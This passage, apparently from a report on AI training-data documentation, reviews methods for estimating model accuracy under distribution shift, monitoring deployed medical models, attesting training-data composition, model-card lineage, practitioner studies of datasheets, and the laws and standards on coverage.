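Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy on shifted data very closely. They took many models trained on the same data, tested each on new examples from the same source and on examples from a different one, and plotted one accuracy against the other. They rescaled both axes with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the points fell close to a line:

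Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data should score about 78% on the shifted data, and one with 95% should score about 87%. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on a second version of ImageNet's test set, and for 98.4% among 162 models that classified satellite images from later years.

Accuracy on familiar data stopped predicting accuracy on new data when the researchers used tissue slides from a new hospital. Among models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy on familiar slides, accuracy on the new slides ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The models had the same training slides, so a coverage statement for those slides could not have distinguished the good models from the bad ones either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows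 that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that the models that are most accurate on familiar data do worst on shifted data.

Drawing the line requires labels for the shifted data and results for several other models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids the need for labels by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. When accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow nearly the same line.

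A clinic with a single model can use the model's confidence scores instead. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a model is right on 90% of the developer's test cases. The developer finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed, say 0.7. If 780 of a clinic's 1,000 unlabelled cases exceed 0.7, the model's estimated accuracy at the clinic is 78%.

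A third approach is to measure how far the local data is from the training data, which is roughly what a reader of a coverage statement does by eye. The theory gives only loose limits. Under the usual bound, accuracy can change by as much as the total variation distance between the two datasets, so at a distance of 0.3, a model with 90% accuracy could fall to 60% or not fall at all. Latent separation, the distance between subgroups inside a model, indicates how much each subgroup's share of the data matters, but not how accurate the model will be. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* gives a way to describe in words how a validation study differs from the intended use, but not to convert those differences into an expected loss of accuracy.

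Reweighting is a more practical version. It gives extra weight to the developer's labelled cases that resemble local ones, then recalculates accuracy. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, this assumes that cases with the same features have the same answers everywhere.

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with reweighting and with an estimate based on the change in average confidence, which is a rough measure of distance. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate was from the true accuracy, on average. "New subgroups" are kinds of animal or object, such as a breed of dog, that are missing from the training data.

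| Test data | Reweighting | Change in confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 4.3 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Animals, familiar subgroups | 11.1 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subgroups | 27.0 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, familiar subgroups | 17.2 | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 31.5 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but its errors were much larger for subgroups with no coverage. An estimate that is off by 11 or 18 points can't detect a ten-point gap. Here a coverage statement would have been useful as a warning not to trust the estimate.

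Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. For example, two hospitals could have identical patient records but define sepsis differently. Any accuracy estimate based on the records alone would be the same for both, although the model's true accuracy would differ.

### How the estimates did in later tests

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing ten of these methods with 1,444 models on 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, it ranks the models by estimated performance and by true accuracy, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings. The table shows six of the datasets and three of the stronger methods. The distance method compares the model's answers on the new data with the true answers in the familiar data.

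| Test data | What changed | ATC | Agreement | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and so on | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| FMoW | Years and regions of satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| CivilComments | Groups mentioned in comments | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied the tissue slides | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
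| CheXpert | Only the worst-performing group of X-ray patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

The methods work well on artificially damaged images, which earlier studies mostly used to test them. But for blond men and for the worst-performing group of X-ray patients, the distance method ranked the models almost backwards, so choosing a model at random would have been better than using the method to choose one.

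Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause. A model that uses sex as a shortcut for hair colour will call blond men dark-haired with high confidence, and a method that estimates accuracy from confidence will then overestimate the model's accuracy. To check this, they tested five methods on one category of picture at a time, such as one kind of animal, where no such shortcut was present. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so the shortcuts seem to cause the poor estimates more than the division into subgroups does.

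The test sets for these groups were small, with only 180 images of blond men, but noise alone is unlikely to produce correlations near −0.8. A bigger limitation is that the study ranked different models on the same group. The benchmark doesn't test what a hospital that already has a model would want to do, which is rank groups of patients by how well that model works for them.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues improved on ATC with a tool called MOVAL. It adjusts confidence scores separately for each class, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They tested it on two sets of everyday photographs and on images of skin lesions. For the skin lesions, they ran a classifier trained on HAM10000 on seven test collections from other institutions.

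Averaged over the three tasks, the accuracy estimates were off by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. The average error was 15.8 points for sensitivity (the share of true cases that a model detects) and 24.1 points for precision (the share of its positive answers that are correct). One of the two photograph tasks had 100 classes, which probably made these averages worse, but the error for sensitivity was still 9.5 points on the other, which had ten. A hospital is likely to care more about sensitivity than about overall accuracy, because low sensitivity means missed cancers, and the estimates of sensitivity are much less reliable.

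MOVAL is also meant for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner. Li and colleagues advise users to check that the patients come from regions and demographic groups similar to those in the original data. This condition excludes many situations where someone would consult a coverage statement. For more severe shifts, they recommend checking the estimate on a small labelled sample.

Two other recent methods use more than a single model's own confidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), combines the model's answers with those of a large general-purpose model, then compares the model's answers with this combined reference. It reports consistent improvements. The method should help when the two models make different mistakes, but if both have trouble with the same household objects in Africa, their agreement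 would be falsely reassuring.

*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models across three moves between hospitals. Its best rank correlation with true performance was 0.943, which for six models means that only one pair of neighbours was in the wrong order. This is encouraging for hospitals choosing between models, but the study covered only six models and ranked them on each hospital's patients as a whole.

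### Simulating a new scanner or group

Another way around missing labels is to alter the labelled images a developer already has. Stammel and colleagues trained an image generator on chest X-rays from two makes of scanner and from both sexes. Training required the scanner and the patient's sex for each image, but not the diagnosis. They then altered test images to look as if they came from the other scanner or from a patient of the other sex, and measured how a pneumonia classifier's performance changed. They compared its performance on the altered images with its performance on real images from that scanner or sex.

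The correlation between the simulated and real changes was 0.93 for scanners, compared with 0.30 for the best of several simple alterations, such as extra contrast. For sex, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.47. The simulation predicted the correct direction of change for every combination of model and scanner, and for 83% of combinations of model and sex.

The 0.93 correlation somewhat overstates how well the method works. Real performance fell on one make of scanner and rose on the other, so a simulation that captured only this difference would get a high correlation. Kendall's tau, which measures how well the simulation ordered the results, was only 0.49. In mammograms, the simulation got the direction of the change right 96% of the time but underestimated the size of the drop.

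Changes between the sexes were smaller, more variable and harder to predict than changes between scanners. This fits the earlier X-ray evidence, in which the scanner mattered more than the patient's sex. The method also can't help with a group for which nobody has enough images to train the generator.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring detects failures instead of forecasting them. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe two forms. If the correct diagnoses eventually become known, a hospital can raise an alarm when

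current performance < performance at validation − δ

where δ is the largest drop it will tolerate. If they don't, it can compare the model's recent outputs with earlier ones. Suppose that a model flagged 8% of patients in January and flags 12% in June. The cause could be an outbreak, a new scanner or a change in record-keeping, and the model may be as accurate as before. The reverse can happen too. If new guidelines change which patients count as having a disease, the model's outputs may stay the same while more of them become wrong.

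A good result at launch doesn't last indefinitely. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, in which models that predicted deaths remained effective for over a year and then gradually got worse. In another study, seven models that predicted kidney injury kept ranking patients well for nine years, but their predicted risks drifted away from the real ones, which a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed.

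A failure in a small group can also be hard to see in an average. If accuracy falls from 85% to 65% for 5% of patients, overall accuracy falls by only one point. A coverage statement can suggest which groups to track separately. Updates also need monitoring, because a model retrained on new data can lose accuracy on rare diseases or subgroups it used to handle well, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

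### Forecasts from documents

A search found no study that compared coverage statements with any of these methods as predictors of failure, and none in which researchers recorded predictions from such documents before testing a model. The comparison of documented hours with Whisper's error rates comes closest to such a test, but its cut-offs were chosen after the results were known.

Researchers have also tried to forecast a model's score from a description of the test. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 published benchmark results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models. They described each test without its name or any results, and asked other models to predict the score from 0 to 100. GPT-5's predictions were off by about 15 points on average, compared with 21 to 23 points for guessing the overall average every time.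 In a small pilot, seven doctoral students were off by 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 for guessing the average on the same questions.

An error of 15 points is too large to detect most of the subgroup gaps described so far, although newer models may forecast better. GPT-5 did better at predicting which of two parts of the same benchmark would be harder, a task similar to ranking subgroups. But the descriptions covered the test and how the researchers ran it, not who was in the training data, so the study shows only that text written before a test can contain some information about the result.

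Measured results seem to be a better basis for a forecast than a coverage statement. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of the known benchmark scores for each of 84 models and predicted them from the remaining scores in the collection. The typical error was 7.6% of the score, or about 6 points for a score of 80. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and benchmarks, and this one predicted scores on familiar benchmarks while the other had only a description to work from. It still suggests that a buyer would learn more in an hour from a model's results on similar tests than from a description of its data.

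## How far can documentation serve as assurance?

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can check, that a system will perform acceptably in a stated use. A hospital that relies on a coverage statement for assurance is making five assumptions:

1. The statement is true.
2. It describes the model that the hospital runs.
3. The attribute it reports, such as skin tone or language, affects the model's performance.
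4. The hospital's patients resemble the people in the data.
5. Someone acts on the statement, for example by not using the model for a group missing from the data.

If one of these is false, the model may still work well, but the document is no longer a reason to expect it.

If the hospital is 90% sure of each of the five assumptions, and they are independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they aren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Even if all five hold, the model can still fail, because wrong labels or a shortcut can cause errors in groups that the data covers well.

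### Can outsiders check the statement?

Anyone can check the documented counts for a public dataset, but many developers keep their training data private to protect patients or trade secrets. Researchers have therefore developed attestation, in which a developer proves a fact about its data or model to a customer or regulator without handing over the data.

In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) tried two ways of proving a group's share of a training set. The one that needs less computation estimates the share from the finished model. The customer trains about 1,000 small models on its own data, with different shares of the group, and then trains a classifier to recognise the share from the numbers in a model's first layer. The customer needs full access to the developer's model, and its own data must come from the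 same population as the developer's.

The test worked well only when the required share was extreme, such as a training set with no women. The researchers set it to wrongly accept 5% of models, and it accepted every model trained on census records that met the no-women requirement. When the requirement was about half women (40% to 60%), it accepted only 13% of the census models that met it and 53% of the hand X-ray models that did.

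A dishonest developer could also make a failing model pass the test by slightly altering its first layer. For most of the required shares in the X-ray task, every altered model passed. Training the test on altered models largely fixed this for X-rays, but for census records the test still wrongly accepted up to 35% of altered models.

In the more demanding, cryptographic method, the developer splits every value in the data into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each of two independent servers. In the simplified example below, 1 means that a patient has dark skin, and all sums keep only the last two digits.

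| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 37 | 82 | 5 | 24 |
| Server 2 | 64 | 18 | 96 | 78 |
| Combined | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each server adds up its own row and reveals only the total. Together the totals show that two of the three patients have dark skin, but neither row on its own shows which two. The servers then train the model on the same split data, so the developer can't submit one dataset for the count and train on another. This works only if the servers follow the rules and don't share their numbers with each other.

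Counting takes little computation, but training this way takes much more. In three tests, training took 18 to 35 minutes and required the servers to exchange 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of data. The networks were tiny by current standards. The one for census records had three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. Duddu, Das and colleagues suggest starting with the less computationally demanding test and keeping the cryptographic one for developers who dispute a rejection.

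Zero-knowledge proofs, another cryptographic option, convince a customer that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that researchers are only beginning to formalise and prototype such proofs for training.

### Proofs from trusted hardware

Special hardware greatly reduces the computation needed for attestation. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses processors with a protected area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read or change. A program in this area reads the dataset and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any record changes. The program then counts the groups or trains the model, and the processor signs the result with a secret key.

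A customer can combine these signed results. If one shows that the dataset with fingerprint X is 30% women, and another shows that the model with fingerprint Y was trained on that dataset, then model Y's training data was 30% women.

Measuring and signing added at most about 2% to the time to calculate group shares and 0.32% to training time. These figures assume the developer already runs its work in the protected area, so they leave out the overhead of moving it there.

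The original system couldn't handle the datasets used to train large language models, because they don't fit in protected memory. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to graphics processors and to data stored outside the protected area. Training programs read such data in random order, so the researchers used a hash that gives the same result whatever the order. The overhead was below 11% for common operations.

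The overhead is probably low enough for a large developer to use this. But customers have to trust the chip makers, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware from their analysis, which is a significant gap if the developer owns the machines.

### What a proven share leaves open

A proof applies to a particular file, and the file may be wrong. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that proofs of training hold relative to a dataset the developer has committed to, and that outside authentication or trusted sources must establish that the data is genuine. The processor will sign the wrong share if raters have labelled many light-skinned patients as dark-skinned, or if the developer has made up the column of skin types.

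Proving a group's share of the training data also doesn't show how accurate the model is. Duddu, Das and colleagues acknowledge that judging fairness requires a separate look at the model's predictions for each group. They still call a suitable mix of training data a prerequisite for fairness, but the experiments on allocation don't support that claim.

The same hardware can attest test results, which would be more useful. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues used it to sign a model's accuracy on a fixed test set, with at most 0.35% overhead, and describe how to do the same for differences between groups. A regulator that wants proof would therefore learn more by asking for accuracy by subgroup on a test set chosen by someone other than the developer. That proof still wouldn't show how the model performs on patients unlike those in the test set.

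### Does the document describe the model in use?

A coverage statement that is accurate when the developer publishes it can be misleading by the time someone uses the model, often because the model has been fine-tuned. In the Dutch speech experiment, fine-tuning Whisper on native adults widened the gap between them and non-native adults. But the new recordings would add only 0.06% to Whisper's original training hours, so an updated coverage statement would look almost the same.

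Epic's second sepsis model is a product with the same problem. Hospital systems retrain it on their own patients, so a single information sheet from Epic can't describe the training data behind every version.

Models that anyone can download make the problem bigger, because other developers fine-tune them, combine them and publish the results under new names. One consequence is what *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* calls "hidden heritage", where a developer trains a model on another model's text, or to imitate its answers, without recording this in a standard way. Someone who downloads the new model can't tell which of its behaviors came from the earlier one, or look up what that model's training data covered. Warnings also get lost as people modify and republish models.

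The paper argues that cards should be one of three layers of control. The card gives information, an acceptable use policy sets limits, and a licence makes those limits enforceable. Among the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, nearly all had a card but only 21% had a use policy. About 61% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which leave little legal room to restrict use.

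The other two layers, the policy and the licence, are useful where the danger is an unsuitable use. For example, a licence can forbid medical diagnosis, whereas a card can only warn against it. Neither layer makes a coverage statement more accurate, though. The paper accepts that developers may disclose selectively, but suggests this would be harder if the card, policy and licence all had to agree. Requiring agreement might expose a contradiction about permitted uses, but all three could agree and still rest on a wrong count of dark-skinned patients.

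The card proposed in the paper would list earlier models and the sources of synthetic data, so readers would at least know where to look. The paper leaves the technical means of preserving this information when someone modifies a model to future work.

Hardware attestation could also help a hospital notice if its supplier had switched models. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues signed individual predictions together with the fingerprint of the model that made them, and the hospital could compare that fingerprint with the one on the card. Signing added 29 to 127 milliseconds to each prediction, which hardly matters for an X-ray but could for live captions.

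### Does the reported attribute matter, and do the patients match?

Even a true and current statement helps only if it covers the right attribute. A table of percentages can't show, for example, that the share of women in the training data matters for skin lesions but hardly matters for chest X-rays. The developer can supply the missing evidence by retraining the model with a different mix or by publishing separate results for men and women.

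The hospital has to check whether its patients match those in the training data, and comparing one attribute at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose that in both the training data and the hospital's own X-rays, half the images are of women and half come from portable scanners. In the training data, every portable image shows a man, but a quarter of the hospital's X-rays are portable images of women. The shares match, yet the training data contains no images like that quarter.

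Documents seldom include counts for such combinations. Developers could report them without revealing individual records, and *Laminator* can attest the share of each subgroup within each diagnosis. But a match on every recorded attribute is not enough if the developer and the hospital define the disease differently, as Epic and the University of Michigan did with sepsis.

### Do readers act on what they read?

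Documents can prevent harm only if people read them and act differently as a result. Some experimental evidence suggests that datasheets make engineers more alert to problems. In a 2021 study by Boyd, data scientists and machine-learning engineers received a dataset and a hypothetical plan for using it, then thought aloud as they worked. Participants who also had a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others, according to Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*.

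The result is encouraging, but Boyd wrote the datasheet for the experiment, and it may have been better than the datasheets engineers usually get. Mentioning an ethical issue is also easier than predicting which groups a model will fail. And people thinking aloud for a researcher may read more carefully than people with a deadline.

In the summer of 2020, Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company, asked them to answer the 51 questions from *Datasheets for Datasets* about a dataset they had used recently, and then interviewed them again.

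Most participants thought documentation was useful, especially for finding datasets and bringing new colleagues up to speed. One team started writing its own datasheets after training a model on a dataset and then discovering that nobody had recorded where the data came from. But participants mostly wanted to know whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset, and gave less thought to whether they should use it or what might go wrong.

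An outsider would have learned little from the answers. Many were only a few words long, and participants often ignored requests for details. Five participants answered some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the dataset shouldn't be used for. Others found it hard to imagine future uses, understandably, since a dataset's makers can't foresee every model that someone will train on it.

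Time was a major obstacle. One participant told the researchers: "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Participants wanted software to do as much of the work as possible, but the designers of datasheets deliberately left the answers to people so that they would think about their choices. Ten of the 14 participants chose datasets that were constantly growing, so any percentages they wrote down would soon have been out of date.

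Fourteen people at one company can't represent the industry, and none of the datasets was medical. The exercise was also clumsier than real documentation work, since participants had to fill in a 15-page form after the data existed. Heger and colleagues state that it is not an evaluation of datasheets. Still, the interviews help explain why so many published documents are thin.

Readers may not read documentation closely. One participant reported that most colleagues only glance at a team's documentation page and then arrange a meeting to ask questions. This works inside a company, but a clinic that downloads a model usually has nobody to ask. Even a clear warning may not change how people use a model. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings, yet tens of thousands of clinicians began using a product built on it.

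### What laws and standards require

Several laws and official documents now deal with training data, but they differ in force and in how much they require about coverage.

| Rule | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Representative data for high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Applies since August 2025 | Public summary of training content for general-purpose models |
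| California's AB 2013 | Took effect in January 2026 | Public summary of training data for generative AI |
| US health-IT rule (HTI-1) | Applied from January 2025; removal proposed in December 2025 | Details of predictive tools supplied with health record software |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Draft from January 2025; not binding | Description of data and results by subgroup |
| NIST documentation standard | Draft from July 2026; voluntary | Templates for datasets and models |

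Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating coverage itself. Training and test data for high-risk systems must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. Another article requires instructions that include the system's performance for specific groups, where appropriate. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and the rest to 2 August 2028.

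"Sufficiently representative" has no numerical threshold. Duddu, Das and colleagues noted that the draft Act specified no technical way to verify compliance. A developer could try to comply by matching the data to the make-up of the population, but that mix doesn't always give the best accuracy. Results for each group would be better evidence that the data was good enough.

Developers of general-purpose models already have to publish a summary of the content they used for training, mainly so that copyright holders and others can exercise their rights. They must also give technical documentation to companies that build on their models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* explains that most models under free and open-source licences are exempt from this second requirement, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.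 The law therefore requires the least documentation for many of the models that people modify most freely.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI offered to people in the state to describe their training data. They must list the sources of their datasets, the approximate number and types of data points, and whether the data includes personal information, copyrighted works or synthetic data. They don't have to give the number of people from each country or demographic group. So a developer could comply fully and readers still couldn't tell which accents a voice assistant will misunderstand.

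The American health-IT rule HTI-1 went further. It required developers of certified health record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supplied, including how well the training data represented different demographic groups, how relevant those data were to the intended setting, and how the tool performed. The rule was designed for tools like Epic's sepsis model. In December 2025, however, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these requirements, so a hospital should check that they still apply before relying on them.

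The FDA's draft guidance recommends that manufacturers show that their data reflects the intended patients, report performance by subgroup and consider including a model card in the public summary. Manufacturers do not have to follow FDA guidance. The agency also lets manufacturers agree on certain future changes to a model with it in advance. This is sensible for software that improves over time, but it makes it more important that each summary identifies the version it describes.

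The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is drafting a document that it hopes will become an international standard. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides basic templates for datasets and models, along with more detailed default versions. Following them is voluntary. The agency asked for comments by 16 September 2026 and will then pass the work to a standards committee.

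The detailed dataset template recommends that developers report known coverage gaps that users might not notice. If a dataset has a defined purpose, developers must also describe how they checked that it was suitable, including whether its distribution was adequate. The template has no separate field for countries or demographic groups.

The model template is looser. It recommends a description of the training data, but lists as optional the results by subgroup, performance under distribution shift and earlier models. A developer could therefore follow the standard without reporting who was in the training data or how well the model works for any group. Amironesei and Dunietz want the templates to suit many kinds of organisation, and allow stricter versions for particular fields. A version for medical AI could require subgroup results, which would help patients more than requiring a longer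 description of the data.

### The case for documents that predict poorly

Documentation can be worth having even if it is a poor guide to which groups a model will fail, because it can take little time to produce. Writing a model card can take less than an hour, whereas detecting a ten-point accuracy gap takes hundreds of labelled cases.

Documentation is most reliable for ruling out plainly unsuitable products. A clinic can tell without a trial that Autoderm can't diagnose scabies, because scabies isn't on its list of diseases. A language missing from a speech recogniser's training data is nearly as strong a warning. Thin coverage of a demographic group is a much weaker one, because models sometimes work well for groups that barely appear in their training data. Refusing to use a good model for those patients could also harm them, so it is better to test the model on that group.

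Documents can help decide what to test first. In the invented example near the beginning, the card marked four of ten subgroups, and these included two of the three where the model failed. A clinic that can test only four subgroups would find 1.2 failures on average by choosing at random and 2 by testing the four marked ones, but testing only marked subgroups would miss the third failure. Testing three marked subgroups and one unmarked one would find about 1.7 on average and might find the third failure.

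Documentation can also improve the work itself. Amironesei and Dunietz observe that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions. A developer who has to record the number of patients over 80 may notice there are none while there is still time to recruit some.

Finally, documentation helps establish who is responsible for a failure. Because Epic had documented an AUROC for its first sepsis model, the researchers in Michigan could show that the model fell short of it. A promise of "diverse" data would have given them no figure to compare with their results. If a supplier states that it never tested a product on children and a hospital uses it on children anyway, the supplier has a much better defence than if it had not said so.

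A hospital should put specific commitments in the purchase contract. These could include the exact version of the model, the groups in the test data, the lowest acceptable accuracy for each group, and a duty to tell the hospital before the model changes.
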